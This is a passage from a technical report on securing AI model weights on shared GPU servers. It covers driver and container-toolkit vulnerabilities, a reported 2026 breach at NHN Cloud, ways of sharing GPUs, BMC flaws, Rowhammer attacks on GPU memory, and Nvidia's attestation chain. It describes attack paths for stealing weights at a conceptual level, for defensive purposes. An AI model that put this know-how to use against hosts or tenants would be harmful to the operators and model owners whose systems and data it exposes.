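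Sorensen and Khlaif demonstrated this with a chatbot on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. One program ran a language model with seven billion weights while another, under a different account, repeatedly read the leftovers. Each read could recover about 5.5 megabytes, adding up to about 181 megabytes per answer. The attacker captured the numbers going into the model's last layer, repeated that layer's calculation with a public copy of the model, and reconstructed the chatbot's answer with high accuracy.

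The attack recovered a chatbot conversation, not the model's weights. The weights stay in the main GPU memory, and only the pieces that a program copies into local memory could leak this way. An attacker who didn't already have the weights would also have found it much harder to turn the leaked data into text. Still, the attacker needed no special privileges and no bug in the chatbot.

GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination were vulnerable. Nvidia's were not, which Sorensen and Khlaif thought might be because academics had shown similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs about a decade earlier. AMD responded by adding a driver mode that clears local memory between programs, but administrators had to turn it on.

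### What outsiders can read, and Nova

Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs require the company's open-source kernel modules, but the CUDA library above those modules and the GSP firmware below them are closed source.

| Component | Where it runs | Source code | Copies on a machine with many containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA library | Inside each program that uses the GPU | Closed | One in each program's memory |
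| Nvidia's kernel modules | In the operating system's kernel | Open | One, which all containers share |
| GSP firmware | On the GPU | Closed | One per GPU |
| Container toolkit | On the host, as administrator, when a container starts | Open | One, which handles every GPU container |
| Nova | In the operating system's kernel | Open | One, in place of Nvidia's modules |

The closed-source CUDA library matters less for isolation than the closed-source firmware. The library has no more privileges than the program that loads it, and an attacker can skip it and send requests directly to the driver, so the driver can't rely on anything the library does. The owner must still trust the library with the weights, because the kernel's checks don't limit what code inside a program does with that program's memory.

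Nova, a new open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, may eventually change the kernel part of the host software. Red Hat engineers announced it in 2024 as the successor to Nouveau, an older driver that volunteers built largely by reverse-engineering Nvidia's hardware. Nova's first parts entered the Linux kernel in 2025. It supports only GPUs that have a GSP, which keeps it fairly small because the GSP's firmware handles most of the tasks the driver would otherwise perform.

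Nova's developers write it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Nvidia's own modules are in C, so programmers have to avoid those errors themselves. In ordinary Rust code, a use-after-free like CVE-2026-24187 would not compile. Rust also prevents some race conditions, but not all.

Rust would do little about CVE-2026-24190 or CVE-2026-65152, because a driver can be valid Rust and still fail to check, or check incorrectly, whether a caller owns a block of memory. Drivers also need some "unsafe" sections, where the compiler relaxes its rules so that the code can deal with hardware directly. Nova runs the same closed GSP firmware as Nvidia's modules, so that firmware stays in the trusted base.

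Nova is also not yet ready to serve models. In 2026 Hubbard was still writing patches for how it starts recent GPUs, and the CUDA library is designed to run on Nvidia's own kernel modules.

### Why a container doesn't remove the driver

Many companies run their serving programs in containers because it's a convenient way to run the same software on many servers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the host's kernel gives it a restricted view of the machine, with its own file system, network and list of processes. Containers don't have their own kernels, so every container on a machine makes its requests to the same host kernel and, for GPU work, the same Nvidia driver.

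A virtual machine with a passthrough GPU has its own kernel and its own copy of the driver. An attacker who breaks that driver controls one virtual machine and still has to get past the hypervisor, whereas one who breaks the driver from inside a container may control the host and everything in the other containers.

Administrators can usually reduce this risk by blocking the kernel requests that a container doesn't need. This is hard for GPUs because CUDA needs the device files and a wide range of driver requests. Google's gVisor handles most of a container's kernel requests itself and passes GPU requests to the real driver only if they are on its list of supported requests. This exposes less of the driver to attack, but an attacker can still exploit a bug in how the driver handles a listed request.

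A model owner can patch the driver in a rented virtual machine, but on a service that runs customers' containers, the company that operates the host chooses the driver version and is responsible for updating it.

#### The container toolkit

The CUDA library must match the kernel driver's version. If each container image (the files a container starts from) carried its own copy, many would stop working whenever the host updated its driver. Nvidia's container toolkit therefore inserts the host's copy of the library, along with the GPU's device files, into each container as it starts.

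To do this, the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host while it handles files and settings from the container's image. On a cloud service where customers bring their own images, attackers may supply some of them. The toolkit must handle that hostile input safely, so it belongs in the trusted base of any machine that uses it.

In September 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked something in a container image and then used it a moment later, when it might have changed. A malicious image could exploit the gap to gain access to the host's whole file system, and the attacker could then take over the host. Nvidia released a fix, but Wiz found a way around it, and Nvidia fixed the problem again in February 2025 as CVE-2025-23359.

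Wiz reported another escape in July 2025. A helper program that the toolkit ran on the host with administrator rights accepted some of its settings from the container's image. Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266) and showed that an image with a three-line build file was enough to take control of the host. Wiz estimated in both 2024 and 2025 that more than a third of cloud environments contained a vulnerable version of the toolkit.

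To use any of these flaws, an attacker must get their own image onto the machine. On a shared AI service, a customer account may be enough. A company that runs only its own images on its own servers is much safer, but someone could still slip a malicious image into its supply chain. In either case, the attacker gains control of the host and access to any weights on its disk or in the memory of other containers.

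### The breach at NHN Cloud

In late November 2026 an intruder broke into South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, and its operator, NHN Cloud, blamed a flaw in an Nvidia driver. The centre opened in October 2023 and serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud added Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 GPUs in August 2026. *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing* (Asia Business Daily) described the centre as home to the country's largest high-performance computing cluster.

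NHN Cloud said the first intrusion attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. By most accounts, it published a notice on its website on 6 December, but *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), a story in the newspaper Herald Business, gives the date as 7 December. Either way, customers had no public warning for about a week.

The attacker used a vulnerability in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container at the Gwangju centre. NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, and found from its records that some customers' virtual servers on those hypervisors had communicated with outside systems. The company said it had not confirmed any leak of personal information.

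NHN Cloud blocked two outside addresses linked to the attack and isolated the machines the attacker had gone through. Faisal adds that the company revoked compromised credentials and suspended an operations-management tool where it had found signs of the intrusion. NHN Cloud reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, began notifying affected customers individually, and set up a way for them to claim compensation.

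#### What NHN Cloud has not explained

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* lists the details that were still undisclosed on 7 December: the CVE, the driver version, the privileges the attacker needed, the type of malware, the group responsible and the number of customers affected. NHN Cloud had also not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. Some reports don't mention this gap. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news item based on state television, says the attacker used the driver flaw to break into the hypervisor itself, which goes further than the other accounts of the notice.

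The published sequence is a little strange. A GPU driver doesn't accept connections from the internet, and flaws like CVE-2026-24190 are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. They would normally help an attacker get out of a container, not into one. Perhaps the attacker was already on the machine, through a customer account or stolen credentials, and used the flaw to reach someone else's container. The notice may also have combined several steps into one.

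It is also unclear how the attacker got from the driver to the hypervisor. If the driver was running in the kernel of a host that also ran virtual machines, one flaw might have been enough. If it was running inside a virtual machine, the attacker needed something more, possibly a second vulnerability. A simpler possibility is that the attacker took over the suspended management tool. Such tools often hold credentials for many servers, so an attacker who controlled one could install software on hypervisors without breaking any isolation. This is a guess, and NHN Cloud's investigation may show something else.

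If the attacker gained control of the hypervisor through the driver, other companies that let customers share GPU hosts may have the same vulnerability. If the attacker used the management tool instead, a driver update would have blocked only the first step of the attack.

Nvidia's bulletin on CVE-2026-65152 concerns the same kind of software and came out a day after the date most reports give for the notice, but that isn't evidence that the attacker used that flaw. NHN Cloud has not named a CVE, and Schock's account of the bulletin doesn't mention the breach. KBY Technologies points out that NHN Cloud blamed the GPU driver, not the container toolkit, so the flaws Wiz found are not an obvious explanation either.

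#### Whether the intruder reached any weights

No report mentions stolen model weights, but the company's statement about personal information doesn't rule out their theft, because a model file is not ordinarily considered personal information. Faisal reports that NHN Cloud said the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed. Such exposure would be much more serious for a customer with a private model, but the Herald Business story by 이 doesn't mention it.

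The traffic to outside systems might have carried stolen files, or it might have been malware contacting its operator for instructions. The amount of data would help to tell these apart, since a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but NHN Cloud has not published that figure.

A customer who had a model loaded on an affected server would have to assume the attacker could have copied it, unless the CPU encrypted the server's memory.

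## The host operating system, the hypervisor and the ways of sharing a GPU

How far an attack on a GPU driver can spread depends on whose operating system runs the driver. Cloud companies rent out GPUs in several arrangements, which differ in who runs the driver, who writes the IOMMU tables and who clears memory between customers. A model owner usually can't change the cloud company's software but can often choose the arrangement.

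### Bare metal and shared containers

With bare-metal rental, the provider rents out a whole physical server with no hypervisor on it. The tenant installs the operating system and the GPU driver, and the tenant's kernel writes the IOMMU tables. Nobody else's programs run on the machine, so a driver flaw that requires a local account helps only an attacker who has already broken in.

The company still decides what is on the server when the tenant arrives. A provisioning system installs the first operating system, and anyone who controls the provisioning system could install a modified operating system that later copies the weights. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 flaws in Nvidia's software for automating this work. The most severe, CVE-2026-65113, rated 9.8 out of 10, was a login credential written into the code. Another flaw left an important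 function without authentication. Nvidia fixed all 14 in version 2.0.

Cleaning up a bare-metal machine after a tenant leaves is also hard. The company has to wipe the disks and clear main memory and GPU memory. It also has to check or rewrite the firmware on the motherboard, network cards and disks, because a tenant with full control of the machine may have altered it.

Tenants that run containers on a shared host trust that host for everything, because they all share the company's kernel, which runs the GPU driver and writes the IOMMU tables.

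### Passthrough and the IOMMU

Whole-GPU passthrough works only because of the IOMMU. A virtual machine's memory addresses start at zero, wherever its memory is located in the server. The guest's driver uses these addresses when it tells the GPU to fetch weights, so without translation the GPU would fetch the wrong memory. Each DMA request carries an identifier for the device that sent it, which the IOMMU uses to find that device's translation table. The hypervisor fills the GPU's table with only the guest's own pages, so the GPU finds the right memory and a hostile guest can't use it to read the memory of the host or another tenant.

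The IOMMU can only block traffic that passes through it. Two GPUs behind the same PCIe switch may be able to reach each other directly, so Linux groups devices that it can't isolate from each other and won't split a group between guests. Operators can configure many switches to send all such traffic through the IOMMU. NVLink traffic never goes through the IOMMU. On servers whose GPUs are connected by NVLink switches, Nvidia's Fabric Manager software controls which GPUs can communicate, so it is part of the trusted base when different tenants have GPUs in the same server.

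Passthrough removes the large Nvidia driver from the host. On a Linux host, a small generic driver called VFIO reserves the GPU for the guest, which loads Nvidia's driver itself. The guest then accesses the GPU through memory-mapped registers, mostly without involving the hypervisor. A tenant who exploits a bug in Nvidia's driver would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the GPU's firmware or the IOMMU's configuration to get beyond the guest.

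Passthrough hardly changes the host's power over the guest. The hypervisor maintains the tables that map the guest's memory to physical memory, so it can map the same pages for itself and read them. It can also pause the guest and save a copy of its memory, including any decrypted weights or keys. And it can take the GPU away, load its own driver and read what is left in GPU memory. Passthrough therefore gives almost no protection against a dishonest administrator unless the CPU encrypts the guest's memory and the GPU has matching protection.

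When a passthrough tenant leaves, the host resets the GPU before assigning it to someone else. The PCIe standard requires that a function-level reset, which restarts one device without restarting the server, leave no readable secrets from the previous user. The cloud company depends on Nvidia having implemented this correctly for the GPU's tens or hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The company can also overwrite the memory, which is safer but keeps the GPU out of service a little longer.

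### SR-IOV and Nvidia's vGPU

Many jobs don't need a whole GPU. Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV) is a PCIe standard that lets one physical device appear as several. The host's driver controls the full device, called the physical function, and uses it to create virtual functions. Each virtual function has its own identifier on the bus, so the IOMMU can keep a separate table for it and the hypervisor can pass it to a different guest. AMD uses SR-IOV to share data-centre GPUs among virtual machines.

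The guest runs a driver for its virtual function and sends ordinary work straight to the hardware. Requests that affect the shared parts of the device go to the host's driver, usually through a small mailbox. The host's driver must therefore be trusted, though it handles far fewer kinds of request than a full driver on a container host.

With SR-IOV, the IOMMU protects main memory, but only the GPU's own hardware and firmware can stop one virtual function from reading another's share of GPU memory. The separation between two tenants' loaded weights therefore depends on the GPU vendor. Before a new tenant gets a virtual function, the host must reset it and have its share of GPU memory scrubbed.

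Nvidia sells its own product for sharing GPUs, called vGPU. On Ampere and later data-centre GPUs, it uses SR-IOV virtual functions, but it also adds a good deal of software to the host. Each guest runs an Nvidia driver designed to control a GPU, but the physical GPU has only one of many of the components that the driver needs to control. The Virtual GPU Manager therefore allocates each guest a fixed share of memory, responds to its driver's control requests and records the virtual GPU's state, which the hypervisor needs when it suspends a guest or moves it to another server. On Linux hosts, the manager consists of Nvidia's kernel driver and a separate process for the virtual GPUs.

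Passthrough removes the large driver from the host, but vGPU brings it back and adds a privileged program that reads messages from guests. A malicious tenant controls their guest's kernel, so they can send that program any message.

Nvidia has fixed several flaws of this type. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes one that could let a malicious guest overflow a buffer in the manager and possibly execute code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes a use-after-free flaw in the manager with similar consequences. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) also lists CVE-2026-24187, the worst flaw in that month's ordinary Linux driver update. The manager includes a version of the same driver, so a host that runs vGPU can have the driver's bugs as well as the manager's.

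#### CVE-2026-47574

The most severe case so far is CVE-2026-47574, the only critical flaw among the 114 in Nvidia's bulletin of 30 September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) places it in the Linux vGPU manager and gives its severity as 9.9. Sixteen of the flaws, including this one, were in vGPU software. Of the other 15, 13 were rated high and two medium, based on subtracting the display-driver counts in Security NEXT from the totals in HardverFokusz.hu.

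Neither account explains how the flaw works. As with CVE-2026-65152, the score implies that the effects spread beyond the flawed component, here probably to the host or other guests. A score of 9.9 also requires an attack that works over a network, although an attack from a guest on its own host normally counts as local. Perhaps Nvidia treated a tenant's remote access to a rented virtual machine as network access.

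It is also unclear which GPUs are affected. HardverFokusz.hu says the update is for the older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, while Security NEXT describes flaws in vGPU software without naming a generation. Someone who keeps model weights on a cloud company's vGPU host usually can't check whether the company has installed the fix.

### Multi-Instance GPU

Virtual GPUs often take turns on the same compute units. With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, an administrator can instead split the chip into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, range of memory, part of the cache and paths between them. Programs in different instances run at the same time and, in principle, never use the same memory hardware.

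MIG can be combined with containers, passthrough or vGPU, so it doesn't determine who runs the driver or writes the IOMMU tables. A container host can give each container its own instance, but the containers still share one driver. A tenant with a passthrough GPU can divide it among their own programs. With vGPU, each virtual machine can have its own instance, and the vGPU manager still runs on the host. In every case, the instances share the GPU's system processor and its firmware.

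Instances also share some hardware. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that all instances used the same last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations. The researchers used it to pass messages between instances that were supposed to be isolated, so the partition was less complete than Nvidia had described. Both sides had to cooperate, however, so the finding doesn't show that a tenant can steal a neighbour's weights.

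The software that sets up the partitions can also fail. Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24197, a flaw in how the driver initialised the hardware that routes memory requests when an administrator changed the partitions. The flaw could let a local user corrupt data or cause a hang. The entry mentions no data leak, but the flaw is worrying because memory routing is closely related to the mechanism that keeps one instance's weights away from another. Before reassigning an instance, the driver has to clear the instance's memory and caches and set up the routing again.

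| Arrangement | Who runs the GPU driver | Who programs the IOMMU | Code that handles the tenant's requests | Reset or scrub between tenants | What the host is trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant's driver, GPU firmware | Disks, all memory, firmware on every board | No host software, but provisioning, remote management and firmware |
| Containers on a shared host | Cloud company | Cloud company | Host's kernel and driver, container toolkit, GPU firmware | GPU memory after every program | Everything |
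| Whole-GPU passthrough | Tenant | Cloud company | Tenant's driver, GPU firmware, a little hypervisor code | Whole GPU and its memory | Guest memory, IOMMU tables, assigning the GPU |
| SR-IOV | Tenant for the virtual function, cloud company for the physical one | Cloud company | GPU hardware and firmware, host's driver for shared functions | The virtual function and its share of memory | As for passthrough, plus dividing the GPU |
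| Nvidia vGPU | Both | Cloud company | vGPU manager, host's driver, GPU firmware | The virtual GPU's state and share of memory | As for SR-IOV, plus the manager |
| MIG | Depends on the arrangement around it | Depends on the arrangement around it | The driver that created the instances, GPU firmware | The instance's memory, caches and routing | As for the arrangement around it |

### The computer that manages the server

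All six arrangements depend on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that administrators use to manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, firmware and usually its own network port, and it runs even when the server is off.

The BMC is also connected to the GPUs. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* mentions that administrators can check a GPU's memory-protection setting through the BMC without going through the CPU. Nvidia's multi-GPU boards also have their own management controller, and Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced firmware fixes for both kinds of controller in its DGX and HGX systems.

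These connections carry status and control messages, so an attacker in the BMC would probably not read the weights through them. A more practical attack would be to restart the server from the attacker's own disk image, or to alter the firmware that starts the operating system. The restart erases the weights from memory, but the service then loads them again on a machine the attacker now controls.

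One example is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The firmware skipped the login for requests that seemed to come from the server itself over an internal link. It identified them partly by a header in the request, which a remote attacker could forge to take full control of the BMC without a password. The security company Eclypsium published the flaw in March 2025 with a severity of 10 out of 10. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight H100 GPUs. In June 2025, it became the first BMC flaw that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of flaws attackers are known to have used.

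AMI issued a fix, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and operators had to take servers out of service to install it. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping BMCs on a separate network, but this doesn't fully protect a bare-metal server, because whoever controls its operating system can often reach the BMC through the internal link.

In 2019, Eclypsium showed that one tenant's changes to a bare-metal server's firmware could remain when the server passed to the next tenant. Its researchers rented a server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit of the baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware, returned the server and rented it again. IBM had removed a user account they had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on each server before giving the server to another customer.

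### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Every boundary described so far assumes that memory keeps the values software wrote to it. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are in closely packed rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from the rows next to it and flip some of their bits, even if the attacker has no permission to access those rows.

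A flipped bit can expose data by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which are also in GPU memory. If an attacker flips the right bit in a page table entry, an address in the attacker's program may lead to memory that belongs to someone else. If that memory holds another page table, the attacker can edit it and read anything in GPU memory, including another user's weights.

Researchers at the University of Toronto first flipped bits in an Nvidia GPU's memory in 2025, with an attack called GPUHammer. They reduced the accuracy of AI models but didn't steal anything. Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two.

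*GPUBreach* (2026), which describes the Toronto group's next attack, mentions two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC can slow these cards by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of their memory.

#### GPUThor

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough on at least one card. Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier GPU attacks put as much effort into decoy rows that distracted this defence as into the rows that caused bit flips. Lin and colleagues worked out when the defence acts and how the GPU merges repeated reads, and used both findings to concentrate on the rows that cause flips. On an A6000 with ECC off, they caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

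With so many bit flips, some fall in the same small block of memory, where ECC can't repair them. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one unrepairable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stops the GPU until someone resets it. They estimated that a cloud server under constant attack would be down for about five and a half hours a day.

The attack also took over the host. It started from an ordinary user's program with permission to use the GPU and ended with administrator rights on the computer, which are enough to read whatever model the machine is serving. Finding suitable weak spots in the memory took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes. The test had a single tenant on the card, so it doesn't show one cloud customer reading another's weights on a GPU with ECC on.

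Lin and colleagues tested the GPUThor attack with ECC enabled only on their own A6000. The other three vulnerable cards were cloud rentals whose provider offered no way to switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack succeeded on all four cards with ECC enabled.

Nvidia now advises combining ECC with the IOMMU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions. Nvidia expects a correctly configured IOMMU to block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The results of Lin and colleagues support this only in part. When ECC detects two flipped bits, the attacker has about ten milliseconds before the GPU stops, and the takeover worked in that time only with the IOMMU off. When three bits flip, ECC can change the block to a wrong value without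 raising an alarm, and the attack then worked even with the IOMMU on. Three-bit errors are much rarer. On the A6000 with ECC, Lin and colleagues found one, compared with 94 two-bit errors, 26 of which were usable.

The IOMMU doesn't fully stop the attack because the GPU still needs access to some of the kernel driver's memory. The earlier GPUBreach attack altered data there and exploited bugs in how the driver handled it. With passthrough, that driver runs in the guest, so the same method would give the attacker control of only their own virtual machine. On a container host, the driver runs in the company's own kernel, so the attacker would gain control of the host.

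#### Which memory is vulnerable

The four vulnerable cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, are Ampere workstation models with GDDR6, a type of memory common in graphics cards. Lin and colleagues tried the same attack on one gigabyte of memory in each of several other GPUs and caused no bit flips. The GPUs they tested included newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and an A30 data-centre card with HBM2, an older generation of HBM. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also found no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e.

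The GPUs that serve the largest models use HBM, so the A30 result is encouraging, but it covers only one card, and Lin and colleagues didn't test an A100 or H100. Their patterns exploited the timing of the defence in one kind of GDDR6 chip, and an attack on HBM would have to be adapted to a different defence. Olgun and colleagues at ETH Zurich did flip bits in HBM2 chips in 2023, but on test boards that gave them much finer control over the memory than a GPU program has.

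Lin and colleagues also point out that the A100 and later server GPUs still use error correction of the same strength, so triple-bit flips would defeat it there too, if anyone could produce them. Some later designs limit the effect of a fault so that it stops only the program that caused it. That makes it harder to crash other tenants' programs but wouldn't prevent a silent takeover. HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chip, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule out multiple flips in one block.

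The underlying problem is in the memory chips, so a driver update can't fix it. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program activates each row. Until GPUs have these, operators can watch for unusual numbers of corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The more dependable option is to keep tenants who don't trust each other on separate GPUs. MIG may be a partial substitute, because hammering affects only nearby rows in the same memory bank and MIG instances are meant to use separate memory hardware.

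## Hardware roots of trust, measured boot and the Caliptra project

Most of the protections described so far depend on a server running the right versions of its firmware and drivers. Someone who rents the server usually can't inspect these, so they need evidence from the hardware that they can check remotely. The evidence starts at a hardware root of trust, which on a Hopper GPU is the FSP with its boot ROM. Google's Titan chip and AWS's NitroTPM support similar checks in those companies' servers.

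### Secure boot and measured boot

At startup, a chip might run a boot ROM, then a small loader, then the main firmware, which manages the chip's memory and can therefore read the weights.

With secure boot, the ROM checks the loader's signature before running it, and the loader does the same for the main firmware. If an attacker replaces the main firmware with their own, the loader won't run it because it lacks a valid signature.

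With measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before running it. The attacker's firmware would start normally, but its hash would already be on record. The record is usually a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(loader))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(main firmware))

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and R₀ is the register's value after a reset. Malicious firmware can add more entries, but it can't feasibly find one that gives the register the value genuine firmware would have produced.

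The two methods also treat outdated firmware differently. Suppose a vendor signs version 1 of the main firmware, finds a flaw in it and releases version 2. Unless the device also has an anti-rollback rule, secure boot will accept version 1 if an attacker reinstalls it, because the old signature is still valid. Measured boot gives a different R₂ for each version, so a remote party can tell them apart.

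Measured boot is useful only if someone checks the record and can withhold something from a machine whose record is wrong. For model weights, that is the decryption key, which a key service can refuse to send.

Many systems use both methods. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes measured boot for virtual machines that use Intel TDX, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory. One register holds the measurement of the virtual machine's first firmware, and a set of others holds measurements of the rest of the boot chain. Programs in the virtual machine can add their own measurements to one register in that set.

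### DICE: a key that changes with the firmware

The record has to reach the remote party in a signed report. If the chip's firmware could use a permanent signing key directly, malicious firmware could sign a false report about itself. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, avoids this by deriving the key partly from the firmware.

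During manufacture, the chip maker stores a random number in the chip's fuses, which it can set only once. This number is the unique device secret (UDS). Each time the chip powers on, its boot ROM hashes the first firmware it is about to run, F, and calculates:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(F))

(private key, public key) = KeyGen(CDI)

HMAC combines a secret with a message so that someone who sees the result can't work out the secret or the result for a different message. Here the result is the compound device identifier (CDI), and KeyGen always derives the same key pair from the same CDI. The hardware then blocks access to the secret, the UDS, until the next reset, so F starts with the CDI and the keys but not the UDS.

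Suppose an attacker changes one instruction in F so that it copies weights out of memory, and gets the modified version, F′, past the signature check. The ROM calculates CDI′ = HMAC(UDS, H(F′)). Because H(F′) differs from H(F), CDI′ differs from CDI, and so do the keys derived from them. The attacker can learn H(F), which isn't secret, but F′ can't calculate the old CDI without the UDS, so it can't sign anything with the old key.

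A remote party still has to know which key belongs to which firmware. The ROM therefore uses another key, which doesn't depend on F, to sign a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the firmware. F′ gets a certificate too, but it contains H(F′), so a remote party that expects H(F) will reject it. Genuine updates also change the key, and the chip issues itself a new certificate when it restarts.

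These protections fail if someone copies the unique device secret (UDS), perhaps in the factory, because they could then calculate the keys for any firmware and sign convincing attestation reports without the device.

The H100 uses a similar method. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which signs its reports. Each GPU also has a unique, permanent Device Identity Key, which signs the certificate for the attestation key.

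### Checking an Nvidia GPU's report

A program called the verifier checks the GPU, usually from inside the confidential virtual machine that will use it. The verifier first generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the GPU through the kernel driver. The GPU includes the nonce in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

#### The certificates and the report

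The verifier then collects five certificates:

| Certificate | What it establishes | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs the report | GPU |
| Device Identity | The individual GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's authority for issuing device identities | Kernel driver |
| Model | The authority above the provisioner | Kernel driver |
| Root | Nvidia itself | Kernel driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

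The verifier checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one below it in the table. Nvidia's root certificate is self-signed, so a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The verifier therefore uses its own copy of Nvidia's root.

Gu and colleagues link the Device Identity Certificate to the GSP's boot ROM. This supports the reply on Nvidia's forum that the GSP signs reports, although Nvidia's patents assign the identity key to SEC2.

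Next the verifier queries Nvidia's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, as it might if someone stole a key. These requests also carry nonces, so an attacker can't replay a reply from before a revocation. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of everything the verifier checks, includes a warning for certificates that Nvidia has put on hold.

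The verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature. It also checks that the nonce matches and that the certificate and report contain the same firmware identifier, which ties the signing key to the firmware as in DICE.

The report has 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with its size and the measurement format. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

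#### The comparison with Nvidia's reference files

The verifier needs reference values to check the hashes against, so it uses the version numbers to download two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) from Nvidia, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the values the manifests allow, and rejects the GPU if any don't match.

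The driver manifest doesn't cover the kernel driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified kernel module. A reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the values without a GPU, but the reply didn't address this.

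A malicious driver could leak the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, so the owner has to detect changes to the driver through the virtual machine's own measured boot. The CPU signs the report.

#### Admitting the GPU

If every check succeeds, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state, which allows the GPU to accept work. NVIDIA says the verifier can do this itself if it has administrator rights.

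The GPU doesn't verify its own attestation report, so a carelessly written start-up script could set the ready state without checking the report. The owner must therefore also verify the virtual machine that sets this state. The documentation for Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation reports, likewise states that trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's protected environment. A key service should receive evidence about both before it releases the key to the weights.

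#### Which steps need Nvidia's online services

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services: one for reference files, one for revocation, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which can do the whole comparison and return a signed result.

| Step | Nvidia online service |
|---|---|
| Collect the report and certificates | None |
| Check the signatures up to Nvidia's root | None, with a local copy of the root |
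| Check for revoked certificates | OCSP service |
| Download the reference files | RIM service |
| Compare the measurements | None with the local verifier, otherwise NRAS |
| Set the GPU to ready | None |

Running the verifier locally therefore removes the need for only one of the three services. The example code in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* includes the addresses of the other two. Intel's Trust Authority also has a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, but it still needs Nvidia's reference files and certificate status.

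Nvidia calls the remote option "Most Secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Its one clear benefit is that a key service can check Nvidia's signature on the result instead of trusting a verifier inside the virtual machine. But the owner then depends on one more service being honest and available. An owner whose key service can examine the raw evidence itself would gain little from the remote option.

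In an isolated facility like the one RAND designed, with one-way data diodes, a verifier couldn't query Nvidia's services. Nvidia offers such customers Trust Outpost, which NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-premises cache of reference files and revocation data, available by agreement. The cache can be out of date, so an isolated site may keep accepting a certificate for some time after Nvidia has revoked it.

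Nvidia identifies the device, supplies the correct values and decides what to revoke. Attestation therefore lets a model owner rely less on the cloud company, but it does not reduce their reliance on Nvidia.

### Caliptra

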